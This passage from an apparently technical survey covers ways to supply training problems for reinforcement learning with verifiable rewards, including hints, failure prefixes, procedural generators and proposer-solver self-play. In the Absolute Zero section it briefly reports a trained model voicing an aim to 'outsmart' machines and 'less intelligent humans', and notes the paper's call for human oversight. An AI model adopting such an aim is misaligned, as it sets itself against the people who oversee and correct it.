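Dynamic sampling doesn't always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a model trained with it stopped improving around step 75 and did worse than one trained without it. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove the correct answers to a problem and leave only inferior ones to compare. DAPO's original filter removes whole groups of answers, so this explanation doesn't fit it.

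*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a different criticism, that dynamic sampling strengthens the penalty for wrong answers more than the reward for rare correct ones. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts. A correct attempt almost always has a wrong one in its group, so the filter keeps it. A wrong attempt has a correct one in its group only about 14% of the time. Discarding the groups with no correct attempt makes the average penalty for a wrong attempt about seven times as large and leaves the average reward for a correct one unchanged. But the discarded attempts all had advantages of zero, and the advantages in each remaining group still add up to zero, so the filter doesn't change the balance between rewards and penalties in the update.

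A more serious drawback is that hard problems rarely pass the filter. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) addresses this by giving harder problems more attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, 8 attempts include at least one success only 15% of the time, but 64 attempts do so 73% of the time. This takes eight times as much sampling compute, and it helps little if the chance of success is almost zero.

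The program can also drop easy problems permanently. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) removed each problem once the model solved it in 90% of attempts, and the model finished with a higher score on new problems. They later tested their full training recipe by undoing one design choice at a time, including this one. Each change made little difference to the final score and mostly slowed the model's progress.

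### Starting partway through a solution

A problem becomes harder if the model continues from a mistake, and easier if it continues from a good start. *Failure-prefix conditioning* uses the first effect to make saturated problems useful again. For each of their 2,147 saturated MATH problems, Kim and colleagues took one wrong attempt and cut it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They had the model continue from each point and chose the one that brought its solve rate closest to 50%. The model then trained on the problem together with this faulty opening, and the verifier checked its final answer as usual.

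The model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems had barely changed the score, and training on new problems of medium difficulty had raised it to slightly less than 44.5%. When Kim and colleagues simply cut every wrong attempt in half, the model scored 44.3% without the extra computation of testing nine openings.

The trained model had become better at recovering from mistakes. On a set of 131 MATH-500 problems, starting from the first 30% of a wrong attempt lowered its solve rate by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. It also gained less from starting with the first 30% of a correct attempt, which raised its solve rate by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original model.

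When progress stopped, Kim and colleagues collected new wrong attempts and trained for a second round. This raised the average by 0.5 points to 45.0%, compared with a gain of 3.9 points in the first round. They tested only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and only on mathematics.

Hints make unsolved problems easier. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) selected 256 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The hint for each problem was the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the model succeed at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts contained a problem with its hint and an instruction to build on it, and the other half contained the problem alone. The model learned only from its own continuations and was never trained to copy the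 hint.

The table compares this with ordinary training on the same problems. HMMT is a difficult American high-school competition whose problems were not in the training set.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
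| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard problems with hints and 1,000 easy ones | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

Ordinary training produced most of the improvement on the hard problems, and hints added another 9.6 points of pass@16. The model had trained on these problems, so the 6.8-point gain on HMMT is better evidence that it learned something general. Training the model to imitate the full human solutions worked much worse, with a pass@16 of 12.4% on the hard problems.

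Hints helped most when the training set also contained many easy problems. Qu and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning favours problems the model already earns rewards on, and that the resulting updates can hold back progress on the rest. A training set that ranges from easy to hard therefore doesn't guarantee that skills learned on the easy problems will carry over to the hard ones.

Qu and colleagues think practice with hints helps the model solve problems without them because the model often goes back over the hint and works through its steps again, so it also practises reaching those steps itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat any part of the hint. It then did better on problems with hints but worse on the same problems without them. They expect hints to fail when the model lacks the knowledge to use them. The method also requires a written solution to each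 problem as well as the final answer, which means more work for human authors.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, take the openings from the model's own successful attempts instead. If the model's solve rate from the beginning is p₀, they estimate its chance of success after a fraction α of a successful attempt as

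p = p₀ + α(1 − p₀)

The program restarts most often from points where √(p(1 − p)) is large, meaning that p, the model's chance of solving the problem from that point, is near one half. If the model solves a problem from the beginning once in 16 attempts (p₀ = 1/16), the best place to restart is 47% of the way through the solution. As p₀ rises to one half, the best place moves back to the beginning. This method beat GRPO on most of the benchmarks tested, but it needs at least one success, or an expert's solution, to start from.

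### Repeating a small set

The simplest remedy is to reuse problems, which works up to a point. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of different problems, ordering them from easy to hard in every run. Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference to the final score, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. A run that needs 50,000 problems could therefore use 2,000 different ones 25 times each.

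Tan and colleagues' result means that repeated problems can substitute for new ones in a run of a given length. A longer run on the same problems may still stop helping, so the result is compatible with the plateau that Chen, Zheng and colleagues saw after five passes through MATH as they kept adding training.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single question. Each step used 128 copies of the question, and the model attempted each copy eight times. With one geometry problem, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

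Training on an algebra question about the wind pressure on a sail worked almost as well. The highest MATH-500 score during training was 74.0%, compared with 74.4% for the geometry problem and 75.2% for the 1,209 problems. The sail question was not especially difficult, since the untrained model usually got everything right up to the last step, the cube root of 2,048. Its recorded answer was also slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of about 12.7. Within 100 training steps the model gave the recorded answer almost every time, but its average benchmark score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. By step 1,860 its solutions to the sail question contained long stretches of multilingual gibberish, yet its solutions to other problems were still readable and often correct.

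Much of the improvement probably came from abilities the model already had. The training included an *entropy term*, which encourages the model to vary its choice of words. Training with this term alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH-500 score to 63.4%, which accounts for about 27 of the 38 points gained. Some of this gain came from better formatting, since the untrained model sometimes repeated itself without giving a final answer. Training with rewards for correct answers but no entropy term did better, reaching 71.8%. But progress then mostly stopped around step 150, as one would expect once nearly every attempt succeeded and the advantages vanished.

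Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning changes a model's preferences among strategies it already has. They compared a model's solutions to 240 questions before and after training on 48,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in the original 16 attempts, though more attempts might have produced it. If training on one problem can shift a model towards strategies that work widely, it could improve results on many other problems without teaching the model anything new.

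*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extended the idea, reporting that a problem designed to combine several sciences worked better than any single existing problem, and better than larger training sets on a range of reasoning tests.

The effect is much weaker in other models. With one example, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average rose only from 17.5% to 19.0%. A small model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved from 60.9% to 71.6% on AMC, another American competition, but reached 80.6% with the full 1,209 problems. Wang and colleagues also used benchmark scores to choose which version of each model to report, so the results look somewhat better than they would on tests that played no part in that choice. Tan and colleagues found that 100 repeats cause overfitting, which is further evidence that one problem can't generally replace a varied set.

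### Where the gains level off

Khatri and colleagues studied what happens when a run continues for a very long time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set repeatedly, and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The solve rate R on those test problems followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting solve rate and A is the level where the curve flattens out. The model has made half its total gain when C reaches C_mid, and B determines how steep the curve is. For the final recipe, ScaleRL, B was about 2 in one comparison. With B at 2, the model makes 90% of its gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times. In the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half correctly predicted the second half and put A at 64.5%.

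A performance ceiling can be hard to predict. Tan and colleagues fitted their shorter runs with a power law, in which the error rate keeps falling towards zero. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of such forecasts also depends on the training data and the subject being tested.

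Factors other than the problems also affected the ceiling. A larger model reached a much higher one, and Khatri and colleagues also raised it by increasing the answer limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, although progress was slower at first. They did not test whether more or harder mathematics problems would raise it, so it is unknown how much of the plateau comes from the training set.

Longer answers can let a model solve problems it could not solve before, as they did for GPT-5-nano in Lu and colleagues' tests. But they can also make the model always solve problems that it used to solve only sometimes.

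None of these methods adds harder problems to the set, and they have fewer useful problems to work with when the model is stronger. Of the 78,000 problems in Lu and colleagues' pool, gpt-oss-120b always solved about 64,000. Failure prefixes could make some of those useful again, but if a model fails once in 1,000 attempts, finding one wrong attempt for each of the 64,000 would take about 64 million attempts. Hints could help only with the roughly 4,900 problems that the model never solved, and some of those have wrong reference answers. To train models much further, developers need new problems, including ones generated from existing problems.

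## Generating problems from rules, texts and hard seeds

A generated problem is useful for verifiable-reward training only if it comes with a correct answer. The answer can come from a program that calculates it, a text that contains it, an older problem with the same answer, or a more capable model, called a *teacher*, that works it out. Teachers mainly help models weaker than themselves, because they can't reliably answer problems beyond their own ability.

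### Problems from rules

A *procedural generator* is a program that makes problems from adjustable settings. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 of them, each with a verifier, covering subjects such as algebra, graphs, logic and games.

One generator makes puzzles about an island where sages always tell the truth and fools always lie. Its settings control how many people there are and how complicated their statements can be. In one puzzle with two people, Zoey says that Riley is a fool, and Riley says that at least one of them is a sage. If Zoey were a sage, Riley would be a fool, but Riley's statement would then be true, and fools never tell the truth. Zoey must therefore be a fool, which makes Riley a sage.

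The generator stores the statements in symbolic form, so a program can find the answer by testing all four combinations of sages and fools. Ten people would give 1,024 combinations, which is still trivial for a program but much harder for a language model reasoning in words. Other settings change only the names, or replace the sages and fools with knights and knaves.

Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. Its score rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, but only from 76.2% to 76.7% on GSM8K, within the margin of error. A Llama model of the same size gained just 1.1 points on MATH. Skills also carried over between some subjects. Training the Qwen model only on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, raised its score on the generated algebra tasks from 24% to 53%.

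Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 problem generators whose difficulty adjusts to the model's skill. Each generator has numbered levels. In the sorting generator, for example, a higher level means a longer list. Training starts at level 0 and draws problems evenly from a range of levels. Once the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the top of the range, the program adds the next level. When the range becomes too wide, the program drops the lowest level. There is no highest level, so difficulty can keep rising as the model improves, as it does in self-play.

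Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed ranges by training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and on multiplication. When the range stopped at level 1, the model mastered everything in it, and the share of problems with mixed results fell to zero. When the range went up to level 100, most problems were at the wrong difficulty. It would also be hard to choose one good range for many generators, since after 400 steps of training on 256 generators, the highest level reached varied from 0 to 12.

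The answers come from programs, which have an advantage over the model because they can run code, which the model may not do during training. They also often need only to check an answer, which can be much easier than finding one. For example, a generator can set an integration problem by differentiating a function and giving the model the derivative to integrate, so the generator never has to integrate anything. The method needs no teacher, so in principle the problems can be harder than any existing model or person could solve.

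Zeng and colleagues tested RLVE on ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that other researchers had trained on 136,000 problems for over 20,000 GPU-hours, until it stopped improving. Training it for another 1,100 GPU-hours on problems from the 400 generators raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing with the old problems for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by only 0.49 points. For a different small model, training on the generators' problems also produced scores about two points higher than training on DeepMath-103K.

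### Endless problems, few patterns

A generator can produce endless problems that all need the same method. A model that has learned to sort by repeatedly picking out the smallest number can use that procedure on any list, though longer lists take more care. Zeng and colleagues designed their levels so that anyone who can solve a harder problem can also solve the easier ones, just as a model that can sort 21 numbers can sort 20. This puts the levels in the right order, but one method may work for all of them.

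An experiment by Zeng and colleagues supports this concern. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 generators and tested them on problems from 50 others. Every model did better when trained on more generators. Even a single generator can supply unlimited problems, so the benefit must have come from the variety of tasks.

Other studies suggest the same. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) notes that an earlier family of tasks, in which a model predicts the output of a chain of text-editing functions, exercises only function composition, and it reverses the task to allow several strategies. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) varied how much the logic in its generated problems could express. All five versions improved a model's average on ordinary benchmarks, but by very different amounts, even when the number of reasoning steps was the same.

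Problems can also be made harder by adding steps or by adding distracting information. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied both, and training that covered both worked better than concentrating on one. Performance at inferring hidden causes from their effects got worse outside the range covered in training. Mixing tasks evenly also worked better than introducing them in stages, so a curriculum that starts with easier tasks doesn't always help.

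Procedural generation therefore relieves the shortage of problems but leaves a shortage of kinds of problem, which people still have to invent. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write generators, but the results were often ambiguous or unreliable, so they built all 400 by hand. *TRON* (2026) has since extended the approach to questions about images, with 520 generators. These collections are far more varied than a single puzzle, but subjects such as medicine and economics are hard to reduce to rules.

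### Questions from ordinary text

Textbooks and online discussions contain much reasoning that ordinary verifiers can't check, such as proofs and long explanations. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) turns such text into multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 replaces an important run of reasoning steps in a passage with a gap and writes several plausible but wrong ways to fill it. The removed text is the correct option, and the verifier only has to compare the model's choice with it.

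One passage explains what happens when ammonia is added to a copper sulfate solution. GPT-5 removed the equation for ammonia reacting with water to form ammonium and hydroxide ions. The wrong options include a reaction that releases an electron. To choose correctly, the model must work out which reaction fits the steps that follow.

The method produced more than 700,000 questions on mathematics, programming and science. When ProRL-1.5B-v2 attempted each question 16 times, about 70% gave mixed results, with some attempts correct and others wrong, compared with 25% of the 136,000 problems it had previously trained on. These figures aren't fully comparable, because most of the new questions have nine options, and random guessing alone would give mixed results on about 85% of such questions.

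The number of options was a compromise. With only three, the model could often find faults in the wrong ones without working out the missing steps. Asking it to write the missing text instead was worse, as it tended to ignore the gap and solve the whole problem from scratch. It failed every attempt at over 83% of the mathematics questions in that format.

Benchmark results are better evidence that the model learns something from the questions, because most of the benchmarks are not multiple-choice. The table shows how much ProRL-1.5B-v2 improved after further training. The run that added the new questions to the old problems took about 1,100 GPU-hours.

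| Subject | Old problems only | With questions from text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.63 points | +2.71 points |
| Programming | +0.95 points | +2.12 points |
| Science | +0.13 points | +3.48 points |

RLVE, with about the same compute, raised the science score by only 0.62 points. Text was also useful in cybersecurity, which had no open set of checkable problems. Lu, Acuna and their coauthors made 180,000 questions from web pages. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on them for 100 steps raised its average on three security benchmarks from 74.6% to 79.0%.

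The answer comes from the source passage, so any mistake in the passage becomes a mistake in the training data. The mathematics passages come mostly from the Art of Problem Solving forum, where solutions are sometimes incomplete. Another language model wrote the solutions for the programming questions. GPT-5 doesn't have to solve each problem, but it must recognise the important steps and write plausible wrong options. The method therefore still depends on a capable teacher, though the difficult reasoning can come from the text.

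### New wording, old answer

A model can also make new problems from old ones without a teacher. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@1*, call their method SvS, short for "self-play with variational problem synthesis", although it involves no opponent. The model attempts each training problem eight times. If it succeeds between one and four times, it is shown each correct solution without the original problem and writes eight problems that could have led to that solution. It then attempts the new problems, and the verifier checks its answers against the original answer.

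Suppose a problem asks for the longer side of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and an area of 24. A correct solution is that the two sides add up to 10 and multiply to 24, so they are 6 and 4. From this solution, the model might write a new problem that asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 24. The answer is still 6, so the new problem doesn't have to be solved to find its answer.

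When writing a new problem, the model can leave out a condition or give away the answer. SvS therefore rewards the model for writing a problem only if one to five of its eight attempts to solve it reach the old answer. If none do, the new problem may have a different answer, and if nearly all do, it may be too easy. This is a rough test, since an ambiguous problem can pass it. The reward also partly trains the model as a proposer, or problem writer.

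Liang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on DAPO's 17,000 problems. Compared with ordinary training, SvS raised pass@32 from 52.5% to 70.8% on AIME 2024 and from 42.4% to 65.2% on AIME 2025. It lowered pass@32 by 3.7 and 1.6 points on the two parts of OlymMATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. The researchers used AIME scores to choose which version of each model to report, which may exaggerate the AIME gains. On the other four tests, the average gain was 2.5 points.

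The next table gives averages over all six tests and compares SvS with simpler ways of adding training.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.5% | 44.6% |
| Ordinary, for longer | 24.6% | 46.3% |
| Extra attempts at hard problems | 21.7% | 50.9% |
| New versions of easier problems | 22.8% | 42.8% |
| SvS | 27.9% | 53.1% |

Much of the improvement in pass@32 came from training more on hard problems. Giving the model more attempts at these problems raised the average by 6.3 points, while SvS raised it by 8.5. The new problems made a clearer difference to pass@1, which extra attempts did not improve. When Liang and colleagues trained on MATH instead, SvS raised pass@32 on all six tests, and the average rose from 38.6% to 54.6%.

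SvS also reduced the loss of variety that often accompanies verifiable-reward training. On MATH-500, the ordinarily trained model fell below the original model when both had many attempts, but the SvS model stayed ahead of the original with up to 1,024 attempts. New wording probably makes it harder to score well by repeating a memorised solution.

A drawback of keeping the old answers is that every problem made from DAPO's set also has a whole-number answer. The model trained on this expanded set scored 75.6% on MATH-500, which includes other kinds of answer, compared with 87.0% after ordinary training. Adding 8,000 problems with other kinds of answer raised the score to 88.6%.

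SvS needs no teacher, but it can't start until the model has solved a problem at least once. It writes each new problem from a solution the model has already found, so the new problem usually calls for much the same mathematics. SvS can make the model more reliable and preserve its range of methods, but it has no direct way to produce problems that need a method the model has never used.

### Growing problems from unsolved ones

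After finding that gpt-oss-120b solved few existing problems in some attempts but not others, Lu and colleagues developed MagicBeanStalk, which starts from problems a model never solves. These *seed problems* can't teach the model directly, but their solutions show what it is missing. In a test with 98 seeds, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b one easier, related problem with a worked solution before each seed. The model then solved 78 of the seeds at least once, and its average solve rate rose from zero to 46.9%.

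The method begins by finding a correct solution to the seed. Five teacher models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, take turns trying to solve it until one reaches the recorded answer. If all five fail, the program discards the seed. Using several teachers helps because even the best one solved only 59 of the 98 test seeds on a single attempt.

A teacher then breaks the seed into two or three easier problems that together cover the skills it needs. To check this, the program shows these problems and their solutions to weaker models and measures whether any of the models get better at solving the seed. If none do, the teacher tries again, up to three times. The program can break up the easier problems in the same way, to a depth of three, which produces a tree with the seed at the top.

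To make new problems, a teacher starts with the simplest problems at the bottom of this tree, called leaves, and writes harder versions of each that use the same skills. Lu and colleagues found that teachers not told to make the leaves harder tended to write easy paraphrases. A teacher then combines the new leaves into a larger problem, in the same way the original pieces fit together, and repeats this up to the top. Along the way, the program discards leaves that the weakest model solves more than 80% of the time and combined problems that that model solves more than 62.5% of the time.

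In an invented example, much easier than the real seeds, the seed problem is to find the last digit of 2^k, where k is the number of divisors of 360. It splits into counting divisors and finding the last digit of a large power. A harder version of the first part is to count only the divisors of 5,040 that are multiples of 6, and a harder version of the second is to find the last *two* digits of a power of 3. The combined problem is to find the last two digits of 3^k, where k is the number of divisors of 5,040 that are multiples of 6. There are 32 such divisors, and 3³² ends in 41. The new problem has the same structure as the old one, but changing the numbers in the old solution isn't enough to solve it.

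Finally, the model that will train on the problems attempts each one eight times. The program keeps a problem only if the model gets between one and seven attempts right and finishes at least one correct answer within the token limit.

Lu and colleagues compared MagicBeanStalk with directly prompting the teachers for variations on a seed. They used about 1,250 seeds that gpt-oss-120b had failed to solve in all eight attempts. MagicBeanStalk produced at least one usable problem from 74.7% of the seeds, compared with 43.8% for direct prompting. It produced about 1,440 usable problems in total, while direct prompting produced about 790.

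MagicBeanStalk also uses more compute, so Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 64 seeds with a slightly larger budget for direct prompting. Direct prompting found problems of the right difficulty for 56 seeds, compared with 48 for MagicBeanStalk, but many of its problems were shallow rewrites. It found problems that were also new and used the seed's main reasoning steps for only 13 seeds, compared with 28 for MagicBeanStalk. A language model judged novelty and reasoning, so these counts are less certain than the solve rates.

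Lu and colleagues then trained gpt-oss-120b on each set of problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. The table shows the model's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks and its score on 47 especially hard competition problems.

| Training problems | Eight benchmarks, 16,000 tokens | Eight benchmarks, 32,000 tokens | 47 hard problems, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 75.9% | 16.2% |
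| Whole source collection | 62.3% | – | – |
| Golden Goose questions | 63.1% | – | – |
| Filtered source collection | 67.0% | 72.0% | 18.9% |
| Direct prompting | 66.8% | 75.6% | 20.6% |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.8% | 77.4% | 27.1% |

Under the shorter limit, MagicBeanStalk raised the score by 8.6 points, compared with 1.1 for the whole source collection and 5.8 for the filtered problems. As with filtering, much of the gain probably came from learning to finish sooner, since it shrank to 1.5 points under the longer limit. The 47 hard problems provide stronger evidence of new ability, because MagicBeanStalk raised the score on them by 10.9 points even under the longer limit, compared with 2.7 for the filtered problems. The comparison with Golden Goose is less direct, because nobody had adjusted its questions to suit gpt-oss-120b.

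The trained model also solved 25.0% of the original seeds at least once, compared with 9.5% when the untrained model tried again. The method worked outside mathematics too. It made 14,200 usable problems from 340 expert questions about corporate credit agreements, and training on these raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores on two finance benchmarks by 6.9 and 2.4 points.

The teachers write the answers to the new problems, and some of these answers are probably wrong. When three leading models reviewed a sample of 150 mathematics problems, all three rejected 8% of the answers, and a majority confirmed 80%. The reviewers might have failed to solve some of the other problems, so the true error rate is uncertain.

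A student can still learn from teachers that are no better than it is on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 72.4% on the eight benchmarks before training, slightly above the 71.6% of Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the three teachers tested under the same 16,000-token limit. Training on the problems made for gpt-oss-120b raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score to 77.9%. Five teachers with several attempts each can solve problems that any one of them would often miss, and the token limit may also have lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score. But the method can't use seeds that no teacher can solve, and the strongest models would have the most to learn from those seeds.

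## Models that set their own problems

The strongest models have no teacher to write problems for them, but they can write their own. In proposer-solver training, a proposer writes problems, a solver attempts them, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. Both roles usually start from the same model. Because the problems can get harder as the solver improves, this method is the closest substitute for a self-play opponent in verifiable-reward training.

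### Alice and Bob

The method is older than reasoning models. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two agents, Alice and Bob, which take turns controlling the same simulated body. Alice acts first, for example by switching on a light and opening a door, and then stops. In one version, Bob must undo what Alice did. In another, the environment resets and Bob must reach the state where Alice stopped.

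If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_A = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

R_B = −γ × t_B

where γ is a constant. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time that was left. Suppose the limit is 80 steps. If Alice spends 10 steps on a task that Bob can't do, t_B is 70 and Alice gets 60γ. A 30-step task that Bob can't do earns only 20γ, so Alice does best with the simplest task that is still beyond Bob. Once Bob can do it as fast as Alice, it earns nothing, and Alice has to find another.

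Alice sets each task by carrying it out, so in the reset version every task is possible. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also consider what would happen if training settled at a point where neither agent could gain by changing its own behaviour alone. They argue that Alice would earn nothing, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than Alice on some task and could improve. Bob would also take the fastest route between any two states, because otherwise Alice could earn a reward by taking a faster one. The argument covers small, predictable environments in which each agent's policy is a table, and it doesn't prove that training ever reaches this point.

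In a maze with a light, a key and a door, Alice at first touched no objects, then set tasks involving one, two and eventually three. An Alice that moved at random never used more than one object. Practice against the trained Alice helped Bob learn a separate task, reaching a flag behind the door, but only when Alice's tasks were similar to it. The reset version did poorly when the light was usually on at the start of practice, because the flag task always began with the light off. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021) later applied the method to robotics.

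### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* uses computer programs, rather than a maze, to show that the tasks a language model sets are possible. Each task consists of a program p, an input i and the output o that the program returns. Hiding one of the three gives a problem to solve.

| Task type | The solver sees | The solver must find | Python's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | program and input | the output | the output matches |
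| Abduction | program and output | an input | running the program on it gives the same output |
| Induction | some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | a program | it gives the right output for every input, including hidden ones |

One model both sets the problems and solves them. To write a deduction or abduction task, it looks at several of its earlier tasks and proposes a different program and input. Python then runs the program and records the output, and the program is rejected if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. For induction, the model takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. The process can start from a single program that returns its input.

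In one abduction task that the model wrote, the program computes the running totals of a list of numbers, looks for a total that exceeds an earlier one by a given target, and returns the earlier one. The solver saw this program and the output 1, and had to find a list and a target that would produce it. It first tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After several more failures it tried [2, −1, 1] with the same target. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The third exceeds the second by 1, so the program returns the second, which is 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the solver's answer is correct because the program gives the required output.

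The solver attempts each task several times, and the proposer's reward depends on the average solve rate r̄:

- 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1
- 1 − r̄ otherwise

If two of eight attempts at the running-totals task succeeded, the proposer would get 0.75. The solver would get 1 for each correct attempt and −0.5 for each wrong one, or −1 if the answer was badly formatted. The update compares each reward with the average for its task type and role, instead of with other attempts at the same problem. The model learns from both roles at once, and the new task joins the store of examples for later proposals.

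*Absolute Zero* describes this reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for a task that the solver almost never solves. Sampling softens this, because very hard tasks often produce no successes at all. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

which is highest when p is about 0.26. With more attempts, the best p is lower.

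The main tests used two 7-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen family, one general and one specialised in programming. For each starting model, the table compares Absolute Zero with the competitor that had the highest average score. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained on 57,000 mathematics problems and AceCoder on 22,000 programming problems.

| Starting model | Training | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
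|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | none | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder | 60.0% | 28.5% | 44.3% |

*Absolute Zero* emphasises that 50.4% is 1.8 points above the best earlier result, Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48.6%, but the two models had different starting points. When both methods started from the same general model, training on the 57,000 problems did better than Absolute Zero, also by 1.8 points. The large gains in mathematics are still striking, because the model practised only on programs.

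Larger programming models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a recipe that used existing problems. It also produced some worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". People don't choose the tasks in this kind of training, but *Absolute Zero* concludes that they still need to oversee it.

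Training the proposer accounted for only 1.4 of the 7 points gained, since the general model still averaged 45.4% when it wrote tasks without any reward. Removing the earlier examples from the prompt lowered the average by 3 points, and so did removing induction. In this experiment, the variety of the tasks mattered more than teaching the model to aim at a particular difficulty.

### A majority vote in place of a verifier

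Python can check answers about programs, but not answers to word problems that the model has just invented. For these, *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the solver's most common answer in place of a verified one.

R-Zero trains two separate copies of a model. The proposer, called the challenger, writes a mathematics problem, and the solver answers it ten times. If a share p̂ of the answers agree with the most common one, the challenger's reward is

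1 − 2 × |p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for writing problems that resemble others in the same batch. The reward peaks when half of the answers agree. After a few steps of training, the challenger writes 8,000 problems. The program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the solver trains on them with the most common answer as the reference. Then the cycle repeats.

Suppose the solver answers 12 five times, 15 three times and 9 twice. The challenger gets the full reward, and training treats 12 as the correct answer. If the real answer is 15, the solver will become less likely to give it. In a sample of problems from the first round, 79% of the majority answers matched those of the judge, GPT-4o, and agreement fell in later rounds.

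Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer and smaller Qwen model, still improved from an average of 42.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks to 49.1% after three rounds. The project page for *R-Zero* shows that problems from an untrained challenger raised the score to 44.4%, and that one round with a trained challenger raised it to 48.1%. The next two rounds together added one percentage point. Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 49.2% to 54.7%.

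Huang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on problems with human-written answers. In that comparison, it averaged 50.6% on the seven benchmarks and R-Zero averaged 49.9%. As with Absolute Zero, problems the model set for itself were almost as useful as an existing collection.

### Questions from documents the solver can't see

If the proposer and solver know the same things, the proposer can't easily test the solver without using the solver's own answers as the standard. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at Meta, gives the proposer extra information. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver sees only the question. A program compares the solver's answer with the one from the document, so the method isn't limited to mathematics and programming.

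One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun, 149.6 million km. Early in training, the proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon. Later, it turned the distance in the passage into a result that the solver had to derive. It described an alien planet whose moon is as wide as ours, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun, and asked how far away the star is. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 149.7 million km. The nearest answer option is the distance given in the passage.

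Liu and colleagues reran the competing methods. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. The OctoThinker models derive from Llama. The "fixed proposer" is a much larger Qwen model that writes the questions but is not trained.

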